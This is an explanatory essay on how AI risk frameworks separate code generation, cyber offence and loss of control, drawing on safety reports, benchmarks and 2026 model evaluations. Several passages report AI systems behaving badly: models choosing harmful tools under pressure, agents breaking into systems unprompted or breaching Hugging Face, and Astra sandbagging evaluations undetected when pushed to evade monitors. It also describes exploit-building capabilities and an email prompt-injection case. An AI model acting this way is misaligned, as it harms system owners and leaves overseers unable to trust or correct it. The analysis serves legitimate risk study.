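# How AI Risk Categories Are Defined and Related: Cyber Offence, Code Generation and Loss of Control

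## What kind of thing each category names

Researchers, AI developers and governments sort the dangers of advanced AI into categories, three of which often appear in the same argument. Code generation means using an AI system to write, edit and repair software. Cyber offence means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems without authorisation, and the term also covers the risk that AI enables this at scale. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The AI systems involved are mostly large language models and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions with little human involvement.

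The three categories name different kinds of thing. Code generation is an ability. Cyber offence is an ability plus a harmful use of it. Loss of control is a situation, and an ability is at most one of its causes. People often make the three sound like degrees of one thing by arguing that a model that writes excellent code can hack, and so could cause a catastrophe (harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic loss).

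### One exploit, four cases

Suppose a common type of web server has a flaw that a short program can use to take over the machine. Security specialists call such a program an exploit. Now suppose an AI model writes exactly the same exploit, character for character, on four occasions.

A hospital hires a penetration tester, an expert who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The tester asks an AI model for an exploit and runs it, and the hospital repairs its server. An extortion gang asks for the same exploit and uses it to lock the hospital's patient records. At another organisation, an AI agent assigned to collect log files lacks permission to open them, so it writes the exploit without being asked and uses it to get in. Elsewhere, an agent is told to attack a practice copy of a server, but the address in its settings is out of date and leads to another company's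 live machine. The agent can see nothing that reveals the error.

The capability is the same throughout. A capability is what an AI system can do when someone makes or lets it try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, adds that a capability always holds "in specific conditions". For example, a model that can write the exploit when given the server's source code may fail without that code.

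Propensity is how often a system does a thing of its own accord, given that it can. Only the log-collecting agent reveals anything about this, and a single run reveals little, since the same agent might break in on one such job in ten or one in a million. (The tester and the gang do learn that the model complies when asked. That is a tendency too, but a different one.)

Affordances are the access, tools and permissions that let a system act on the world. In all four cases, a system without a network connection can only output the exploit as text.

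The remaining terms concern what happens around the model. The actor is whoever's decision leads to the harm. This is the gang in one case, arguably the agent in another, and perhaps whoever forgot to update the settings in the case of the wrong address. The outcome is what follows, such as a repaired server or locked patient records. Severity is how bad the outcome is. If the gang attacks a hobbyist's photo site instead of a hospital, the code and the intent are the same, but the outcome is much less severe. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so the exploit alone is not enough to determine the risk.

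### Why a high score on one axis says little about another

Code generation is only a capability. Cyber offence involves a capability, an actor and a target whose owner has not agreed to the attack, so a penetration tester's work falls outside it despite requiring the same skill. Loss of control describes a relation between people and a system. A criminal gang's model that does what the gang tells it is still under the gang's control.

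Bengio and colleagues explicitly separate three factors that would allow loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They divide the environment into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system has access to, and what it has permission to do. A programming test gives evidence about only part of the first factor, capabilities.

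Experiments are needed to show whether capability and propensity diverge in actual models. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is meant to isolate propensity. It gives models a task and two simulated tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warns them against the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while the pressure rises, for example through deadlines or shrinking resources. The harmful tool is ready-made, so a model needs no hacking skill to choose it. The benchmark has 5,874 such tasks across cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model copying or deploying itself without oversight), and biological and chemical security.

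Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names without changing their function or the warnings. They found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity across the models they tested.

The setup is harsh. If the safe tool never works, a model that keeps trying to finish the job has only one route left, so the scores describe behaviour under that constraint and not in ordinary use. They also come from 2025 models acting on simulated systems. I think most readers would still accept the o4-mini result, in which renaming a tool changed the model's behaviour although it cannot have changed the model's skill. The result also shows that a propensity is not one fixed number per model but depends on the circumstances, which anyone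 quoting it should state.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* supports separating capabilities from propensities, using milder material. The paper extends item response theory, the statistics behind many human ability tests, so that one model covers both. One sample item offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability and $500 with 1% probability. The item has no right answer, and the choice indicates how risk-averse the system is. Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. Capability and propensity are therefore separate properties, but a test score can reflect both, so a reader may mistake caution for inability.

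Affordances are the easiest of these properties for people to change. *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)* treats a system's capabilities as a ceiling and its affordances as one factor in how close the system gets to it. It advises asking whether the task needs a given affordance at all, then listing every action the affordance would enable and using permissions to narrow it. However, the paper adds that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances. In that case a capability, persuasion, would produce an affordance, so a change in one property can cause a change in another even though the two are distinct.

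### Three ways of sorting AI risks

Most published schemes sort risks by how the harm comes about, and none of the three main ones has "code generation" as a heading.

By 2019 it was already common to divide AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this division covers only the last step in a causal chain, and added a third perspective, structure, meaning how a technology and the incentives around it shape each other. The three categories differ in whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm: the malicious person's for misuse, and the engineer's for an accident. For a structural risk, changing any one party's behaviour would leave the danger roughly unchanged.

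The article's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped bring on the war even though the trains ran as intended. The article's AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which at first looked like a failure of the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad to a new chief executive. The article also discusses cyber operations, where states come under pressure to penetrate each other's networks first if AI strengthens attack more than defence, even when none of them wants a conflict.

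Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, based roughly on whether someone intended the harm, the system failed, or widespread use changed society for the worse. They classify cyberattacks as malicious use, and both loss of control and flawed computer code as malfunctions. Flawed code is the only risk on their list that is directly about programming.

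The categories do not fit neatly under the headings, and loss of control can touch all three. It could include a person deliberately directing a system to undermine human control, which sounds like malicious use. It also has a passive form, in which people gradually hand over decisions through over-reliance, and similar scenarios are partly covered under systemic risks.

At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out four areas:

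- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises among many people, organisations or systems, and no change to a single one of them would have prevented it.

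The scheme is meant to match each risk with a suitable defence. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. Against misalignment, the developer trains the model better and also treats it as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, covers most mistakes. Shah and colleagues deliberately avoid basing the scheme on concrete domains, giving cyber offence and loss of human control as examples of such domains. They also say that the four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which would be both misuse and misalignment.

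Applied to the exploit, the definitions give the following. The penetration tester is missing because that case contains no harm to sort.

| Case | Accident, misuse, structure | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion gang | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Agent that breaks in to collect logs | Accident | Malfunction | Misalignment |
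| Agent with the wrong address | Accident | Malfunction | Mistake |

Only the DeepMind scheme separates the two agents, and it does so by what the system knew, which is hard to establish for a language model. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias from training. A structural reading could also apply to any of the rows. For example, if the log-collecting agent had wide network access because its owner was racing a competitor, its case closely parallels the Uber story.

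### A legal text that keeps sources and risks apart

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its first appendix distinguishes risks from their sources. It defines a risk source as a factor that, alone or with others, might give rise to systemic risk.

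The appendix lists 14 capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities, operating autonomously, evading human oversight and automating AI research and development. A separate list has 10 propensities, such as misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have). The log-collecting agent would be a fair example of lawlessness. The last list has 13 affordances and other sources, including access to tools, the level of human oversight, and the number and motivation of malicious actors.

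Four risks follow: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber therefore appears both as a capability and as a risk. Loss of control appears only as a risk, and its possible causes are spread across all three lists of sources. Ordinary programming isn't listed, though the lists are open-ended, so this doesn't rule it out as a source of risk. The nearest entries are hacking, tool use and research automation, all of which programming skill might contribute to.

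"Systemic" has different meanings in these texts. In the Code, all four risks are "systemic", a term the AI Act reserves for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from AI's spread through society, which include neither cyberattacks nor active loss of control.

### The example argument

The argument from good code to catastrophe has two steps and three branches.

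1. Step 1: the model writes software well.
2. Step 2: it can therefore break into real systems.

- Branch A, from step 2: people use it to cause mass harm.
- Branch B, from step 2: the system itself acts outside its instructions and cannot be stopped.
- Branch C, from step 1: it speeds up AI research until its successors outrun oversight.

Serious work describes parts of all this. Bengio and colleagues report that progress in software engineering has raised concern about more frequent and severe cyberattacks, which is the route through step 2 to branch A. For branch B, they list offensive abilities among those that could help a system resist attempts to regain control. For branch C, they connect the automation of AI research with faster loss of control. Shah and colleagues describe the mechanism as a feedback loop in which automated research produces more numerous and more efficient AI systems,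 which automate still more research.

Each step adds something the previous one lacked. Step 1 names a capability. Step 2 names a different capability and, with the word "real", also assumes some access to defended systems. Branch A requires an actor with harmful intent and a very severe outcome. Branch B requires a propensity, and affordances that last long enough for people to fail to stop the system. Branch C requires research ability but no hacking, so a person could reject step 2 and still accept Branch C.

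Only branch A's wording includes the harm. Branches B and C end with a system beyond anyone's control, and concluding that catastrophe would follow requires the further premise that such a system would do damage on that scale.

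## How cyber offence is defined and where its thresholds lie

"AI cyber risk" can mean three things. People can use an AI system to attack someone else's computers. They can also attack the AI system itself, for example by hiding instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. An AI agent can also attack a computer system even though nobody told it to, as the log-collecting agent did with its exploit.

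The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation, has one chapter on AI's impact on offensive and defensive capabilities and another on new threats from deploying and using AI systems. Attackers' use of AI as a tool belongs in the capabilities chapter. A hijacked assistant, or an agent that breaks into systems unprompted, fits better in the deployment chapter, since neither can do harm until someone deploys it.

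*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) sorts the dangers by source: a malicious user, malicious data from outside, or the model's own unpredictable behaviour when nobody is attacking. Rescorla notes that people usually class unprompted misbehaviour as AI safety and attacks as AI security, though the line can blur. In one of his examples, an email makes an AI assistant leak the user's other emails when it summarises the message. The assistant needs no hacking skill to do this, so a test of hacking skill would miss the danger. Rescorla writes that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, mostly by limiting its affordances.

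Developers' cyber thresholds mainly concern hacking skill. They are relevant to AI used as a tool for attacks and to agents that attack unprompted, but hardly relevant to attacks on AI systems themselves.

### The EU's definition

Cyber offence is one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission defines it there as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could do this by making attacks much easier for malicious people to start, or by greatly increasing what an operation can achieve, for instance by automating the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits.

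This definition covers an actor, a kind of target and a scale of attack, and it mentions skills only as means of carrying out such attacks. The Commission also wants developers to settle doubts about its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm. A model with excellent hacking skills could therefore pose little risk of cyber offence, for instance if only the maintainers of the software it tests could use it.

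Under the Code, each developer must set and justify its own risk tiers, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of how the company does this, and the company also uses it for California's frontier AI law. When announcing the new framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The older framework contains the company's High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity.

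### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice.

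There are also two ways to reach Critical. A model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity "without human intervention" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. Or the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

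Neither cyber threshold specifies who is using the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons does. A model meets it by giving meaningful help to a "novice" with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. That threshold is based on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than without it. The cyber wording about removing bottlenecks comes close to uplift, but it doesn't set a baseline year either.

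| Threshold or definition | Skill | Actor helped | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber High | Automating operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | None named | Reasonably hardened systems, for whole operations | Separate entry |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Building zero-day exploits, or devising new attacks | None named | Hardened systems, many of them critical for the zero-day route | Separate entry |
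| OpenAI, biological and chemical High | Helping to create known threats | Novice | None named | Separate entry |
| EU Code, cyber offence | Examples only | Malicious actors | Any, including critical infrastructure | Large-scale attacks |

OpenAI's concern at the High threshold is that automation will multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical threshold, its concern is that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

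The framework also covers attacks that a model carries out without human instruction. A model at High that can also carry out long plans without direction might get past the monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that constrain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The framework therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a High model, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI lists the ability to carry out long plans separately as "Long-range Autonomy", which it is still researching and has not given a High or Critical level.

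Before OpenAI tracks a risk category, it looks for a plausible causal route from a skill to severe harm and asks whether people could already have caused that harm with older tools. Evaluators then test each model for the skill. A positive result means the model is skilled enough for OpenAI's argument about harm to apply, but the evaluation does not test that argument.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

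OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The second claim is much stronger, although a cautious developer may take similar precautions in both cases.

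Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a second set from 20 high-severity, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this set, Astra got its own code to run much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, or zero-days.

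Experts also assessed Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

These results are serious, but the examples in the announcement are narrower than the threshold. They cover two targets, a browser and an operating system, whereas the Critical wording requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI also used private benchmarks, so its full evidence may well be broader. Its plain-language summary of the label is looser than the threshold. The summary replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which would allow some human help, and adds the condition "with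 the right tools and access".

Outside tests found similar gains but clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or marked route to the goal. Astra did better than Sol at the Easy, Medium and Hard levels and exploited several zero-days, but it left most Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the Elite level. These failures are compatible with the Critical label, since a model can break into many hardened systems and still fail on many others, but they show that the label can't mean a model is able to hack anything.

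The label describes ability under favourable conditions. OpenAI's benchmark results for Astra reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, not the default configuration. How likely Astra is to take part in an attack depends on other factors.

One factor is how well the safeguards against misuse hold. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also has further filters behind the model's own refusals. Estimating the number of attacks from these rates would require knowing how many people try, how often they can retry and what they attack.

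A more skilled model does not necessarily attack unprompted more often. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model the chance to break into surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, while Astra, the more skilled model, never did. A model can also carry out a real attack without having the Critical label. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before Astra became the first model to receive the label.

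A score of zero in a simulation does not mean that Astra will never misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra still received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This makes low scores harder to trust, although it is not evidence that Astra hid anything in the honeypot tests.

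The designation is even weaker evidence of harm. Taking over one browser or machine falls far short of causing thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For harm on that scale, someone or something would have to attack a vital target, the defenders would have to fail, and the damage would have to spread. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra two days after the designation. Under its framework, then, a model can have Critical ability and still pose a low enough risk to be released.

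### The announced rewrite

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. Later that month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. The new version should combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and better reflect the environments in which models operate.

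OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, so the High and Critical wording of April 2025 still stands, but OpenAI's practice has changed. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The company was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI's safety decisions therefore take into account internet access, which is an affordance, and evidence of alignment, which concerns propensity, as well as the skill that its cyber thresholds describe.

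The Hugging Face breach shows one reason for the change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that starts only at a certain level of skill gives no protection when the developer underestimates the model's skill.

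### Why a skill threshold cannot measure net risk

Hacking skill is dual-use, meaning it serves both good and bad purposes. OpenAI's definition of the cybersecurity category includes help with defence as well as offence. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether someone then repairs it or exploits it. OpenAI is reporting the two zero-days from the V8 test to the software's maintainers, but a criminal with the same output could have used them in an attack.

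Suppose a model finds the flaw in the hospital's web server. The discovery makes hospitals safer if the maintainers learn of it first and hospitals install the repair within a week, but it may leave them worse off if the extortion gang learns of it first or hospitals take a year to update. Net risk depends on who has access, how quickly each side acts and how many machines stay unrepaired. A skill threshold doesn't measure these factors, because the model's test score is the same in each case.

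Such a threshold still makes sense as a trigger for precautions, because a developer can test a model's skill before release, when nobody yet knows who will use it against whom.

In July 2026, Rescorla judged that AI was helping attackers more than defenders and might continue to do so for some time. That judgement could become outdated if defenders learn to repair software as quickly as AI finds its flaws. He considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, partly because they can turn to open models, whose weights are public and whose behaviour nobody can restrict. He argues that policy for those models has to focus on the effects of misuse.

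Restrictions on a hosted model, which users can reach only through its developer, also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. The company planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cyber work first, and then to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. This would give defenders a head start only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere.

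## Code generation, and how far it carries over to hacking

Step 1 of the example argument is that a model writes software well. The usual evidence is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks. The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) calls the de facto standard for "real-world" coding ability. People often take its rankings as a measure of general coding skill.

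### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real problem report on GitHub, where the projects' developers share their code. One report concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of data a variable holds.

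The model receives the report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other group passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

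So a model has to find its way around a large, unfamiliar project, as a working programmer does. The weak point is the hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote to check their own fix, even though other fixes may be just as good. In the pyreverse case, the developers added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by name, but the report never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before its patch's behaviour is tested.

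### Why OpenAI abandoned two versions of it

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Expert engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to routinely include the SWE-bench Verified score when announcing new models. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many bad tasks had passed the review. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description left out. For example,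 the description of one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, mentioned one fault, but the tests covered three.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, but that is enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. If 16% of the tasks are close to impossible, scores should level off at around 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

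The other reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks and answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce developers' original fixes or details of the task descriptions for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

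Overly strict tests lower a model's score when it solves a problem in its own way, while memorised answers raise its score. The score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by software engineers found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

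If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones can score at most 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because OpenAI found that some tests are so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied from the projects' change histories.

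*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* accepts that recent generations of models have clearly improved at many kinds of coding. It objects that a SWE-bench score can't show why a model improved, since the gain may come from practice at the benchmark's format. Gains across many benchmarks, including ones unrelated to code, are better evidence of general improvement. Step 1 is therefore safe enough to accept for today's leading models. But a difference of a few points on either benchmark is poor evidence of which model programs better, and worse evidence of which one could hack.

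### The risks that come with writing code

Good programming harms nobody by itself, so risk schemes seldom give it a category. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, a model that solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one try at each. The paper also included an early analysis of the risks of using such a model widely, under headings that included over-reliance, misalignment, effects on jobs, and security.

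They warned that Codex could produce vulnerable code, so qualified people should review its output. They also thought that criminals could misuse it, but judged that it was not skilled enough to materially lower the barrier to writing malware. In a less well-known finding on misalignment, they reported that when a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. This finding therefore concerns the model's propensity rather than its skill.

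People still mix up three risks under the heading of code generation. One is insecure code, as when a model writes a booking system for a hospital and leaves an unintended security hole in it. A patch can pass all of SWE-bench's tests and still let an intruder in, because the tests check whether the reported problem is fixed and the rest of the code still works.

Another risk is that a model helps someone write malicious code. An extortion gang, for example, needs a program that encrypts every file on a machine, and writing one is fairly ordinary programming. A backup company might want something very similar, so the risk depends on who is asking and whether the model refuses.

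In branch C of the example argument, AI developers use code that works as intended to speed up AI research. This requires neither a security hole nor a criminal. A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about the others. For instance, refusing to write malware does not make a hospital's booking system more secure.

### What an attack is made of

Step 2 is the claim that a model that writes software well can break into real systems. Dividing the gang's attack on the hospital into separate tasks helps show how much of that work is programming.

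- **Finding a flaw.** Someone reads the web server's code, or probes the running server, until a mistake turns up.
- **Writing a working exploit.** The mistake may only crash the server. The gang needs the server to run the gang's own commands.
- **Chaining steps across a network.** The patient records are probably on another machine, so the gang has to look around, collect passwords and move from one computer to the next.
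- **Doing this against active defenders.** The hospital's security staff and software watch for intruders and try to shut them out.

Of the steps in an attack, finding a flaw is the closest to everyday programming, because people who repair software also have to work out where the code does something its developers didn't intend. The main difference is that they usually start from a report, as in SWE-bench, and an attacker has none. Writing an exploit is also programming, but it takes detailed knowledge that most programmers can ignore, such as how a machine arranges its memory. Moving through a network takes short scripts and a lot of planning. Avoiding defenders depends mostly on stealth and patience, which coding benchmarks don't measure.

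A benchmark from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tests two of these neighbouring skills separately. On one track, an agent gets the source code of a faulty program, without a description of the fault, and has to produce a file that crashes it. On the other, the agent gets a crashing file and the crash report and has to repair the program. The repair track resembles SWE-bench. The crash track covers the beginning of an attack but stops short of an exploit.

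### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Much of the public evidence about these two parts comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic first gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claims that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

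One of its finds, a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, shows how similar finding flaws is to debugging. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver confirms which parts have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. In OpenBSD, a confirmation could delete the only gap on the list and then make the system add a new one after it, which would crash the machine. For this to happen, a single number had to be both below one value and above a higher one. That would normally be impossible, but these numbers wrap around like the mileage counter in an old car, and OpenBSD failed to check one end of the range. An attacker could choose a number so far out that both comparisons came out true.

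Finding this flaw required very careful reading of code but no intrusion. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings.

The ability to develop exploits came later. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model released in February 2026, could program very well and was already good at finding and repairing flaws, but its success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero in Anthropic's tests. When Carlini and colleagues had it exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Inferring step 2 from coding scores alone in February would have led to the wrong conclusion about exploits,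 but by April it would have been a mistake to rule that step out.

Outside researchers have since built benchmarks that show where models get stuck. ExploitBench, on which Astra later scored 100%, uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and divides the route from triggering a flaw to running code of the attacker's choice into 16 abilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress in turning them into something useful to an attacker, such as a way to read or change protected memory. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 21 of the 41. No other model did so on any of them with the standard setup.

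Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The testers switched off security protections for that comparison, so neither number is a success rate against fully protected software.

Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger from another computer. After several thousand scans, it couldn't exploit any of them because Linux has several layers of defence. It succeeded only when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine and combined two to four flaws to gain full control.

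### Where the hacking skill comes from

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills. They call them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This is the strongest statement of step 2 by people who know how the model was made. But they don't describe an experiment that separates the effects of the three improvements, so their account would still be true if the jump in exploits came mostly from the ability to reason through a long task and only a little from coding. "Not explicitly trained" also leaves open how much writing about security the model read in training.

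GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The designation can't show how much of the model's hacking skill came from learning to program, because OpenAI had also trained it directly to find software flaws, and applied the designation as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model met the threshold.

A more direct comparison suggests that coding skill carries over poorly to hacking. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested two open models with extra training in software engineering on hacking challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The larger one did worse on every set of challenges than a general-purpose model of the same size, and the smaller one solved nothing. A model of the larger size that was trained on records of hacking challenges solved 33.4%.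 Similarly, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's coding model of that name was about as good at hacking as its peers. With ten tries at each of 40 professional-level challenges, it solved 25%, while its peers solved between 17% and 27%.

The results refute the simple version of step 2, in which any training that improves coding also improves hacking. But these models were small or mid-sized, and narrow training can make a model worse at everything else, so the results don't refute Anthropic's account, which is about broad gains in a far larger model.

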